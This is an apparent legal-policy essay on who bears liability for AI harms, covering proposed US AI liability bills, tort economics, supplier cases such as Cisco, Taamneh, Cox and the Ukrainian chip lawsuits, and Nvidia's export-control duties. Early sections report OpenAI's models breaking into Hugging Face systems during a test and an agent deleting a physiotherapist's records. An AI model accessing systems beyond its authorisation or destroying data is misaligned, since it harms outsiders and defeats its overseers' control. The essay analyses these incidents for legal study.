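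The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the break-in happened during such testing, and the government could answer that the test stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet. The date of the bill's text may explain the exclusion. Lieu's published text dates from July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, although Lieu and Moran formally introduced the bill on July 23. By August, Lieu was citing unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass the bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

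The ARCH Act would almost certainly not apply, because the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The Hawley–Murphy bill fits best. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, since it was measuring how well they could do so, and a court would therefore only have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable. But even if Congress passes the bill, prosecutors could not use its criminal provisions against OpenAI for what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the event.

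### The exemption for suppliers

Under the ARCH Act, only a developer of a powerful model can be liable. The Act lists several exempt groups, including companies that supply "compute, cloud hosting, networking, storage" or similar infrastructure. It doesn't name chip designers, but the general rule exempts them too.

The exemption covers an infrastructure supplier only if it does not direct or "materially shape" the model's design, training, testing or release, and is neither the developer nor under the same day-to-day management as the developer. Meta and Google would therefore stay liable for their own powerful models, whatever else they supply. A cloud company that merely owns shares in a developer would be exempt. The hard cases would be like those under the component-parts rule. For example, if a chip designer sent engineers to help a customer plan a training run, a court would have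 to decide whether the engineers shaped the model or only made the hardware work.

Exempt companies remain liable under all other laws. The physiotherapist could still sue a platform operator for negligence, and Arm would still be liable for a defective chip.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats a company that hosts an AI model for others as a distributor. The company can be jointly liable if the model is defective and the company's own conduct contributed to the harm. A cloud company that offers other firms' models could therefore be exempt under the institute's other bill but liable under this one. Neither bill lists companies that only sell chips as liable parties.

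### The cheapest avoider of harm

The best economic argument for the exemption comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society doesn't waste money on a more expensive one. The institute's product liability bill uses similar reasoning when it describes developers as "best positioned to prevent harm", because they control the design, training data and test results.

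Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost outsiders $500 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The developer could monitor the agent and restrict its network access, the businesses using it could approve risky steps, and the chip designer could build stronger barriers between jobs running on the same chip.

| Party | Yearly cost of the precaution | Reduction in risk | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
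|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2 million | 60% | $6 million | $4 million |
| Deployers, together | $1 million | 30% | $3 million | $2 million |
| Chip designer | $20 million | 5% | $0.5 million | –$19.5 million |

These figures are invented, and each row assumes that nobody else acts. The developer offers the largest net benefit, so it should act first, which would cut the expected loss to $4 million. The deployers' approvals would then avoid 30% of that, or $1.2 million, at a cost of $1 million, so they would still be just worthwhile. That would leave an expected loss of $2.8 million, and the chip designer would spend $20 million to avoid 5% of it, or $140,000.

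On these numbers, exempting the chip designer has no downside, while exempting the deployers could discourage a useful precaution. Ordinary negligence law may correct this, because a business that refuses to spend $1 million to prevent $1.2 million of expected harm looks careless. That is a good reason for the ARCH Act to leave other law in place.

The result for the chip designer depends heavily on how many agents its chip runs. The $20 million feature would protect every customer, so if 143 similar agents ran on the same chip, it would be worth building even after everyone else had acted. This is most plausible for basic protections such as memory isolation, and much less plausible for a feature meant to stop agents from making bad decisions.

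Strict liability for developers might produce such a feature anyway, since safer chips would save developers money and they should be willing to pay more for them. But many developers rent their computing, so they would have to request safer chips through a platform operator, which has no liability of its own under the ARCH Act. Each developer might also wait for the others to pay for the feature.

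The July break-in fits the argument reasonably well. OpenAI announced improvements to its own isolation, monitoring and access controls, none of which required a new processor. Other companies, including the vendor of the flawed software and Hugging Face, could also have prevented parts of the attack, but only OpenAI knew the test was happening.

The case for exempting platform operators is weaker than the case for exempting chip designers. The confirmation step that Railway lacked in the PocketOS case would probably have cost very little. A platform operator can also stop a running job, and earlier proposals would have required cloud providers to know more about their customers. The ARCH Act's exemption would not have helped Railway, since the deletion was not a catastrophe, but in a catastrophe the same precaution might prevent billions of dollars in damage.

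### When the liable company cannot pay

The cheapest-avoider argument assumes that the company that should take the precaution can pay for the damage. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what happens when it can't. Victims go without compensation, and the company has too little reason to be careful because it cannot lose more than it owns.

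Suppose a developer with $8 billion in assets and insurance has a model that could cause $50 billion of damage. Victims could recover at most 16% of their losses from the developer, and little more from the deployers. Suppose also that a precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the annual chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $250 million a year, but the developer's by only $40 million, because it could never pay more than $8 billion. A developer that cares only about money will not take the precaution, even under strict liability.

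The ARCH Act's findings describe harm on a scale that "no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider" can absorb or insure against, but they don't address whether the developer can. Some developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. But investors would value a company less highly just after its model had caused a catastrophe, so much of that wealth could disappear when the victims needed compensation.

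A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defends strict liability against the objection that it would hold back innovation. It argues that developers would only pay for the harm they cause, and that without this rule they pass the risk on to other people. That is a good answer for losses a developer can afford, but even under strict liability, other people bear the risk of losses beyond that amount.

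A large chip designer could pay much more. Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025. If a designer that rich were jointly liable in the example, the victims could collect the missing $42 billion from it. The designer would then gain $210 million a year from the developer's precaution, so it would have a strong reason to require the precaution as a condition of sale. It could do this without changing its chips, much as a bank requires a borrower to insure a house.

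This is a serious argument, because only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a chip designer could in principle check each of them. But the designer would have to judge how well they train and test their models, and it has little experience doing that. It might find it easier to add the same surcharge to every chip, so a careful hospital would pay as much per chip as a reckless developer. Some customers would buy chips from foreign makers that American courts couldn't reach. Liability might also be unfair to the designer, which may have done nothing except sell a working part.

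Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, even if the deployer neither modified nor misused the system. The physiotherapist could then claim from the bookkeepers for a defect in an agent that the bookkeepers had no means of testing. The bookkeepers could seek repayment from the developer, but a bankrupt developer has little to repay them with. The rule might make large companies more careful about whose agents they buy, but it does little for victims when the deployer is a four-person firm.

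Weil has also suggested in his academic work that courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that nearly became uninsurable disasters, so that a developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in might be a candidate, although lawyers would argue at length about how close it came to something worse.

Nuclear law offers a more established solution. In most countries with nuclear power, a plant's operator is liable for an accident and must have insurance or other funds available, while its suppliers are exempt. In the United States, each plant carries $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a valve maker was at fault.

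The ARCH Act copies the exemption but not the insurance, and it doesn't require developers to hold any funds. To stop developers from pushing their liability onto smaller companies, one clause cancels any contract that requires anyone other than a powerful developer to "indemnify" such a developer, meaning cover its losses. Read literally, that includes insurance policies. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a short exception for insurers would fix it. Requiring developers to carry insurance would do more for victims, and legislators could add a levy on AI chips to help fund a pool for larger losses. Chip designers would then contribute without being liable for how developers train their models.

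## Lawsuits against suppliers: Cisco in China and chips in Russian weapons

American courts have more experience with suppliers whose customers did harm on purpose than with cases like the physiotherapist's records, which nobody set out to destroy, or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's staff did not tell their models to attack. Victims who sue such suppliers often rely on secondary liability, which is liability for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. The usual form is aiding and abetting. Many states follow a rule from an older restatement of tort law, under which a helper is liable if it knows that another person is breaching a legal duty and gives that person substantial help or encouragement.

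A getaway driver easily meets this test, but the dealer who sold the robbers their car usually doesn't. Two groups of lawsuits concern hardware suppliers that fall between the two. In the first, Cisco allegedly built a surveillance system for the Chinese authorities. In the second, chips and radios from other American companies allegedly reached Russian forces in Ukraine.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

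Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the network equipment maker Cisco in 2011. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) sets out their allegations. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, for tracking Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco competed hard for the work. Its executives met Chinese leaders, and its brochures advertised its technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. After winning the contracts, Cisco allegedly had engineers in the United States build software that recognised patterns in believers' internet use and identified individuals. It then upgraded and supported the system for years.

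The plaintiffs were thirteen Chinese nationals and one American. According to Scheffer in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, their lawyers said that interrogators used information from the Golden Shield while torturing the plaintiffs, and confronted one man with his own emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, supported the plaintiffs in a brief to the court.

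No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Cisco has long denied customising its products for censorship or repression. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, says the company lawfully sold networking hardware and software. Customisation matters because if Cisco sold China the same routers it sold everyone else, its position was much like Intel's when it sells a server processor, but software that identifies members of a banned religion is much harder to explain innocently.

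The plaintiffs relied on two federal statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' civil claims for violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign state's authority. The American plaintiff sued two Cisco executives under the 1991 Act.

A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco, holding by 6 votes to 3 that judges may not create new kinds of claim under the 1789 statute. In 2004 the court had said that judges could create a few, if countries widely accepted the rule and the practical consequences were tolerable. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion ended that possibility because such cases nearly always affect foreign policy, which is the job of the president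 and Congress, and because only Congress should create rights to sue. Since the plaintiffs had no valid claim for the underlying abuses, they also had no claim for assistance with those abuses.

This part of the ruling had little to do with suppliers, because the same reasoning would bar a claim under the 1789 statute against the interrogators themselves. The 1991 Act still allows claims against torturers.

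The part of the ruling about the 1991 Act does concern helpers. The Act never mentions aiding and abetting, and the court read "subjects" to mean that the defendant causes the victim to undergo torture, whereas a helper may be several steps removed from it. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, only Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with this result. She gave the example of a company that sets up a torture chamber and supplies all the tools. In her view, that company subjects people to torture, but after the ruling its victims can't sue it under the Act for aiding torture.

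Sotomayor dissented on the 1789 statute, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that judges could consider foreign policy case by case, and that this case posed little risk. She pointed out that the US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China had not objected to the lawsuit, though it had objected to an earlier one. She also noted that plaintiffs had filed only about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Her argument is persuasive on the facts of the case, except that the US government had taken Cisco's side. Barrett answered that judges shouldn't make this assessment at all.

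### What victims can still try

Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) concludes that the decision effectively ends modern litigation under the 1789 statute. The only claims left involve piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Victims can still sue in state and foreign courts, as Scheffer points out, so his claim that the ruling cleared the way for American companies to help repressive governments overstates the law. But victims have lost some bargaining power. Plaintiffs rarely won final judgments under the statute, but some obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, and White & Case expects fewer of those.

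Congress could also create the missing claim. It did so for terrorism in 2016, when it amended the Antiterrorism Act to let victims sue those who knowingly give substantial help to the attackers. Lawsuits against companies under the Act have become more common in recent years, according to Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026). But the Act protects only Americans, and the 2016 amendment applies only to attacks by groups that the US government has listed as terrorist organisations. Almost none of the Falun Gong or Ukrainian plaintiffs could have used it.

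State law is the most practical option for plaintiffs. Seven weeks after the *Cisco* ruling, Ukrainian victims sued another American network equipment company, Ubiquiti, using only state-law claims. Such plaintiffs need no special right to sue under international law, but they must meet filing deadlines, argue over which country's law applies, and satisfy the ordinary requirements of tort.

### Ordinary service and knowing help

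The leading modern case on aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023 under the 2016 amendment. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to stop it, and recommended its posts to users.

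The court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that a helper must have "consciously and culpably" taken part in the wrong so as to help it succeed, a phrase Sotomayor quoted in her *Cisco* dissent. The platforms had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its posts to users the same way they matched cooking videos. Nobody had alleged that the platforms gave special help with the nightclub attack. The court compared them to phone companies, which aren't accomplices when customers arrange drug deals by phone.

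Courts consider knowledge and help together, so strong evidence of one can partly make up for weaker evidence of the other. *Taamneh* relied heavily on a 1983 case about Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch. She kept his accounts and typed the letters he used to sell stolen goods. When Welch killed a householder during a burglary, a court held Hamilton liable too, although she had no part in the killing. Her work was ordinary, but she did it for one criminal for years, in circumstances that made his business obvious.

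A supplier can also be culpable for ordinary sales. The court cited a 1943 case about a registered drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. A chip order could look similar if it made sense only as part of a crime, but that is hard to imagine for server processors, because a criminal's order for a thousand of them looks much like an insurance company's.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the chip trade, because the defendants sold hardware through intermediaries. Mexico sued American gun makers for aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to cartel traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular dealers whom the makers were helping to break the law, and failing to supervise dealers more closely was at most indifference. By the same reasoning, a chip designer is not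 an accomplice to its distributors' illegal sales merely because it knows that some of them are probably dishonest.

### Cox v. Sony and knowledge of particular customers

Twitter knew only in general that terrorists used its platform, but the internet provider Cox had notices about particular accounts. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices about customers illegally sharing music. They said Cox kept repeat offenders to protect its subscription income, yet disconnected customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court threw out that sum but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

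On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, so continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service was tailored to it.

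All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Sotomayor wrote separately to object to the narrow rule. She would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Under *Cox*, a supplier that learns a particular customer is infringing copyright can keep selling to that customer as long as it neither encourages the infringement nor designs its service for it. But *Cox* doesn't cover cases about injuries or hacking, so a state court could still find that continuing to supply a buyer after learning of its specific crimes amounts to knowing, substantial help.

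The idea of a tailored service could protect most chip designers if courts applied it more widely. Even a chip marketed for agents, such as Arm's, isn't tailored to wrongdoing. The alleged Falun Gong software would be a good example of a product that is.

### Chips in missiles and drones

On December 10, 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments (TI) and Mouser, an electronics distributor owned by Berkshire Hathaway. The suits concern attacks between 2023 and 2025. B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured* reports that one attack involved Iranian-made drones with components linked to Intel and AMD, and the others involved Russian cruise and ballistic missiles. The plaintiffs include victims of the July 2024 strike on Okhmatdyt, Ukraine's largest children's hospital. Attacks on Kyiv that day killed 33 people,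 according to the Kyiv Independent.

The plaintiffs' main claim is that the companies were negligent in selling chips to intermediaries that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia, as Curriden (2025), a legal journalist, reported. The plaintiffs don't claim that Intel wanted anyone to bomb a hospital. According to Particle.news' *Ukrainians Sue TI, AMD and Intel in Texas Over Chips*, the complaints allege that buyers could place bulk orders online by ticking a box promising the chips would not go to sanctioned countries. Mouser allegedly helped pass chips to shell companies that Russian proxies controlled.

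The plaintiffs' lawyer Mikal Watts says that the companies knew their chips were reaching Russia. They could hardly deny having heard of the problem by the time of the later attacks, because Ukrainian investigators had been finding American parts in Russian weapons since 2022, and a US Senate subcommittee questioned executives from Intel, AMD and TI about it in September 2024. That hearing is useful evidence only for chips sold afterwards, so it can't show what the companies knew before the hospital strike two months earlier. General warnings like these also don't identify a particular dishonest buyer.

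The companies deny wrongdoing and say they stopped selling to Russia and comply with sanctions, according to TechRadar's *Intel, AMD accused of 'willful ignorance'*. In February 2026 they got the cases moved from state to federal court. Curriden (2026) suggested in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* that they might regret the move.

At a hearing in May, the companies asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the claims on three main grounds, as Curriden (2026) reported in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*:

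- **Causation.** TI's lawyer said that the plaintiffs had not shown that these companies' chips were in the weapons that injured them, or that the chips got there through misconduct.
- **Federal law.** Intel's lawyer argued that federal export rules override state negligence claims.
- **Time.** The companies said that some plaintiffs had missed Texas's two-year deadline. The plaintiffs replied that people under bombardment couldn't be expected to sue on time, and that war suspends the deadline in Texas.

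When Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care required, the plaintiffs' lawyer Robert Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense". He also pointed to the companies' duty under export rules to know their customers and look for red flags. This second answer was better because it gives a jury a definite standard for judging the companies' conduct.

Julian also argued that the United States had promised in 1994 to defend Ukraine in return for giving up its nuclear weapons, and that Texan companies shared that promise. This argument was weaker, because the 1994 agreement contained assurances to respect Ukraine's borders but no commitment to defend them, and TI was not a party to the agreement.

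On July 1, 2026, Fitzwater dismissed the case. According to Curriden's *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms* (2026), he rejected the argument that federal law overrides the claims but held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. They needed to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the harm would not have happened without it.

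The ruling is only a limited victory for the chip industry. If other judges agree with Fitzwater about federal law, a company can follow the export rules and still face a negligence claim in Texas, but his view doesn't bind other courts.

### Tracing one chip to one attack

The Ukrainian plaintiffs will find it difficult to prove causation. Suppose investigators recover a Texas Instruments (TI) chip from the missile that hit a playground. The plaintiffs still have to find out how the chip got there. TI may have sold it carelessly to a shell company, but a lawful customer may also have resold its surplus, or somebody may have stolen it. The plaintiffs then have to show that a proper check by TI would have stopped the attack. If Russia could have bought an equivalent chip elsewhere within a week, it's hard to say that TI's carelessness made the difference.

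The excuse that someone else would have sold the product is often weak ethically, but it can decide a negligence case because the law usually requires proof that the victim would have escaped harm if the defendant had been careful.

A drone that Ukraine shot down on August 12, 2026, contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from American companies, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Ukraine's military intelligence agency found American timing chips with date codes as late as March 2026. Those chips can't have come from stock that Russia bought before the 2022 export ban, and a recent date gives investigators fewer possible sellers to check. But an official in charge of Ukraine's sanctions policy said such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries. A missile that explodes in a hospital may also leave fewer readable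 parts than a downed drone.

The evidence on whether American parts can be replaced is mixed. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in one older type of Russian drone, but American parts still accounted for more than 70% in two newer jet-powered types. In a case about the newer drones, an American supplier would therefore have more trouble arguing that it was replaceable.

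Courts occasionally relax the requirement to identify the maker. In 1980, California's highest court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue several makers, each for damages in proportion to its market share. Those makers all sold the same drug, but chips differ and most do no harm, so a company's share of the chip market is a poor measure of its share of the chips in missiles. Texas's highest court declined to adopt this approach in a 1989 asbestos case.

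### The Ubiquiti variant

On August 11, 2026, seven Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti in New York for more than $75 million, plus punitive damages. Ubiquiti makes radio bridges, antennas that connect devices up to 100 kilometres apart. The complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), alleges that Russian units use the equipment to send live drone footage to commanders, who then decide whom to attack. One plaintiff is a doctor whose husband died in Kherson when a drone dropped a bomb through their car's windscreen.

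The complaint alleges much more specific knowledge than the Dallas suits do. It says that exports to Russia rose by more than 60% after the invasion, when they should have been zero, and that Ubiquiti still hadn't cut off a prominent Czech distributor after journalists exposed it. Tens of thousands of devices in Russia and occupied Ukraine allegedly contacted Ubiquiti's servers for software updates, which would mean the company could see where its equipment was and kept servicing it.

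The plaintiffs accuse Ubiquiti of aiding and abetting assault and battery, but they also bring claims that don't require it to have taken part in a wrong. One is negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun makers in 2001 because the victims hadn't linked the makers to particular dealers who supplied criminals. The plaintiffs suing Ubiquiti try to show that kind of link by naming distributors and describing the devices' contact with the company.

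The design claim is more unusual. The plaintiffs say the radios are defective because Ubiquiti left out a kill switch, and they want the court to order the company to disable unauthorised devices remotely, according to *Ukrainians sue tech company over use of its equipment by Russian army*. They point out that SpaceX deactivated satellite terminals that Russian forces were using in drones. If a court accepted that hardware is defective because its maker can't switch it off, chip designers would soon face the same argument. Ubiquiti could reply that a kill switch might cut off civilians or give hackers a way to shut down lawful networks.

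When TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* appeared, Ubiquiti hadn't commented and no American or European authority had charged it. The complaint's account of what the company knew relies partly on *Ubiquiti*, an investigation by Ahn, Spendley and colleagues for the news site Hunterbrook. An investment fund linked to Hunterbrook was betting that Ubiquiti's shares would fall. The bet doesn't make the reporting false, but a court will want to see the shipping and server records.

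### The facts that matter

| Case | Did the supplier customise its product for the harmful use? | What it knew | Support after the sale | Who did the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cisco* | Yes, allegedly | The campaign and its targets, allegedly | Upgrades and engineering, allegedly | Chinese officials, on purpose |
| *Taamneh* | No | Terrorists used its platform | The same service as everyone else | A terrorist, on purpose |
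| *Cox* | No | Which accounts were accused | Internet access | Customers, on purpose |
| Dallas suits | No | Chips were reaching Russia; particular buyers in dispute | Not central to the claims | Russian forces, on purpose |
| Ubiquiti | No | Particular distributors and device locations, allegedly | Software updates, allegedly | Russian forces, on purpose |
| Bookkeepers' agent | No | Some agents will go wrong | Perhaps updates to the chip's built-in software | Nobody, on purpose |

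Customisation is the strongest evidence against a supplier because it can show what the supplier wanted the product to do. Adapting a chip to run an agent faster doesn't show that the chip designer wanted to assist a wrong if the agent's work is lawful. The designer would have to adapt the chip for the wrongful act itself, for example to help a surveillance agency identify members of a religion more quickly.

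The more specific a designer's knowledge is, the more it matters. A designer that reads about AI-related break-ins in the news knows roughly what Twitter knew about terrorists. It is in a much worse position if a hospital sends it a letter identifying the attacker and showing that the designer sold the attacker its servers, though *Cox* suggests that even this would not be enough for liability in a copyright case.

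Continuing support matters because it gives the supplier a chance to learn what the customer is doing and to stop helping. A designer that sends the same security update to every chip is still offering an ordinary service. If its engineers spend a month improving one buyer's system after the hospital's letter arrives, its position is closer to Linda Hamilton's.

In negligence cases, courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the causal link between a supplier's carelessness and the harm, which helps the supplier. The exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, as when a locksmith gives a stranger the keys to someone else's house and the stranger burgles it. The Ukrainian plaintiffs need that exception because Russian soldiers chose to fire the weapons.

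### When nobody meant any harm

Aiding and abetting fits the physiotherapist's case badly because there was no deliberate wrong for the chip designer to assist. The law can't treat the agent as a wrongdoer, and the bookkeepers thought they were clearing out rubbish. The bookkeepers may have been careless, and courts have sometimes held people liable for encouraging carelessness, such as a passenger who urges a driver to race. But that passenger can see what is happening, while the chip designer didn't know that the bookkeepers existed.

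The Hugging Face break-in raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's models entered systems its staff hadn't sent them to, so a supplier of OpenAI's chips could hardly have known it was helping with a break-in.

Negligence fits both cases better because it doesn't require intent and no deliberate crime breaks the causal link. The bookkeepers' carelessness was foreseeable, and a later user's ordinary carelessness usually doesn't excuse whoever was careless earlier.

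The chip designer would still probably win. The physiotherapist would have to name a precaution that the designer should have taken, and no processor can distinguish her records from files that are safe to delete. She would also face the problem that defeated the Ukrainians in July, because a different processor would have deleted the same files. Her claim would also be weaker because her loss is mainly financial.

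A chip designer could lose a different negligence case. Suppose it learns in March that a flaw in its processor lets one customer's job overwrite another's memory. It has a fix ready in April but holds it back until September because the fix would slow the chip during a sales campaign. In June, an agent sorting invoices for a furniture shop overwrites part of a hospital's dosage list on the same server, and a patient receives ten times the right dose. Nobody at the shop did anything wrong, so the designer can't have aided and abetted anyone. But it knew about the danger and delayed an inexpensive fix, and the patient was physically injured. If the patient can show from the server's logs that the fix would have prevented the overwriting, the case is strong.

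The two kinds of liability also give companies different incentives to learn about their customers. Under aiding and abetting, a supplier is usually safer if it knows less, although courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge. Ubiquiti's alleged contact with its devices is now evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer might advise other hardware companies to collect less data. Negligence weakens that incentive, since a company can be liable for what it should have known. But courts then have to decide how much a chip designer should find out about thousands of customers, and they can't do that with "common sense" alone.

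## Nvidia, chip smuggling and the duty to know where chips are

Export control rules specify how much a chip seller must find out about its customers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions. The restrictions also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because US export law applies to many foreign products that depend on American technology. They are meant to protect national security and provide no compensation to people harmed by a chip, but they give chip designers duties that continue after a sale.

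### What a seller must check

Before an export, the seller has to answer four questions:

1. What is the product? Accelerators above a certain performance need a licence for many countries. A host processor such as Arm's AGI CPU probably falls below that level.
2. Where is it going, including any country the buyer will send it on to?
3. Who will receive it? BIS publishes lists of companies that need special permission or can't buy at all.
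4. What will they use it for? Work on nuclear weapons, for example, requires a licence almost everywhere.

The seller can usually accept the buyer's answers unless it notices a red flag, BIS's term for a sign that something is wrong. BIS's examples include a buyer whose business has no use for the product, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. In May 2025 BIS added some for AI chips, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling. After noticing a red flag, the seller has to investigate and hold the order until it gets a satisfactory explanation.

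Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. If the four bookkeepers ordered 500 accelerator servers for delivery to a freight warehouse in Kuala Lumpur and wanted no help installing them, a salesperson who filled the order without asking why could not claim ignorance.

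Even after a controlled product is delivered, nobody may sell, move or service it if they know it was exported illegally. If Nvidia learned that servers in Shenzhen had been smuggled, its engineers couldn't repair them. This is stricter than the copyright rule in *Cox*, which lets an internet provider keep serving a customer it knows is breaking the law.

### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and it doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the law. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, although it said it had believed the sales were legal. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could cost a large chip designer far more than a fine.

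A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $1 million per violation. The civil penalty for a $20 million shipment could reach $40 million, but only a criminal conviction can lead to prison.

A company that ships a chip to China without a required licence can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. But if Nvidia lawfully sells accelerators to a server maker in Taiwan and a reseller three steps later smuggles them into China, the reseller is the one who made the illegal export. Nvidia generally broke the law only if it helped bring about the export or made the sale knowing the chips would be smuggled. Most smuggling inquiries into a chip designer therefore depend mainly on what its staff knew and when.

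### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The figure is very uncertain because researchers must estimate undetected smuggling from known cases. Feldgoise says indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and they can be diverted at each sale.

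*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that prosecutors in four federal cases since 2025 have described much the same route, through shell companies and false paperwork. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to identify other likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that the conspirators set up dummy machines to deceive inspectors. They didn't charge Super Micro itself. If the allegations are true, Nvidia's own checks had little chance of catching the scheme, because the person vouching for the buyer was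 a senior figure at Nvidia's direct customer.

Nvidia had a much closer view of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, and Huang later told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let them look inside some boxes of servers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

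A customer's refusal to let its supplier open boxes is a very clear red flag by BIS's standards, and Nvidia was right to stop sales. It is harder to tell whether Nvidia missed earlier signs. Huang's undisclosed affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, makes it harder for Nvidia to show that it judged this customer impartially. Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he didn't believe she was a spy.

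### Huang before the Senate

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he blamed the "very complicated" supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres that use its chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together.

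Huang's explanation of the supply chain matches Feldgoise's and is a good reason not to blame Nvidia for every chip that ends up in China. It is a weaker defense in the case of Megaspeed, because Nvidia's staff had inspected Megaspeed's buildings. No company can stop smuggling alone, and Nvidia, for example, can't search ships or question witnesses under oath. But these limits don't show whether Nvidia did everything it could by itself.

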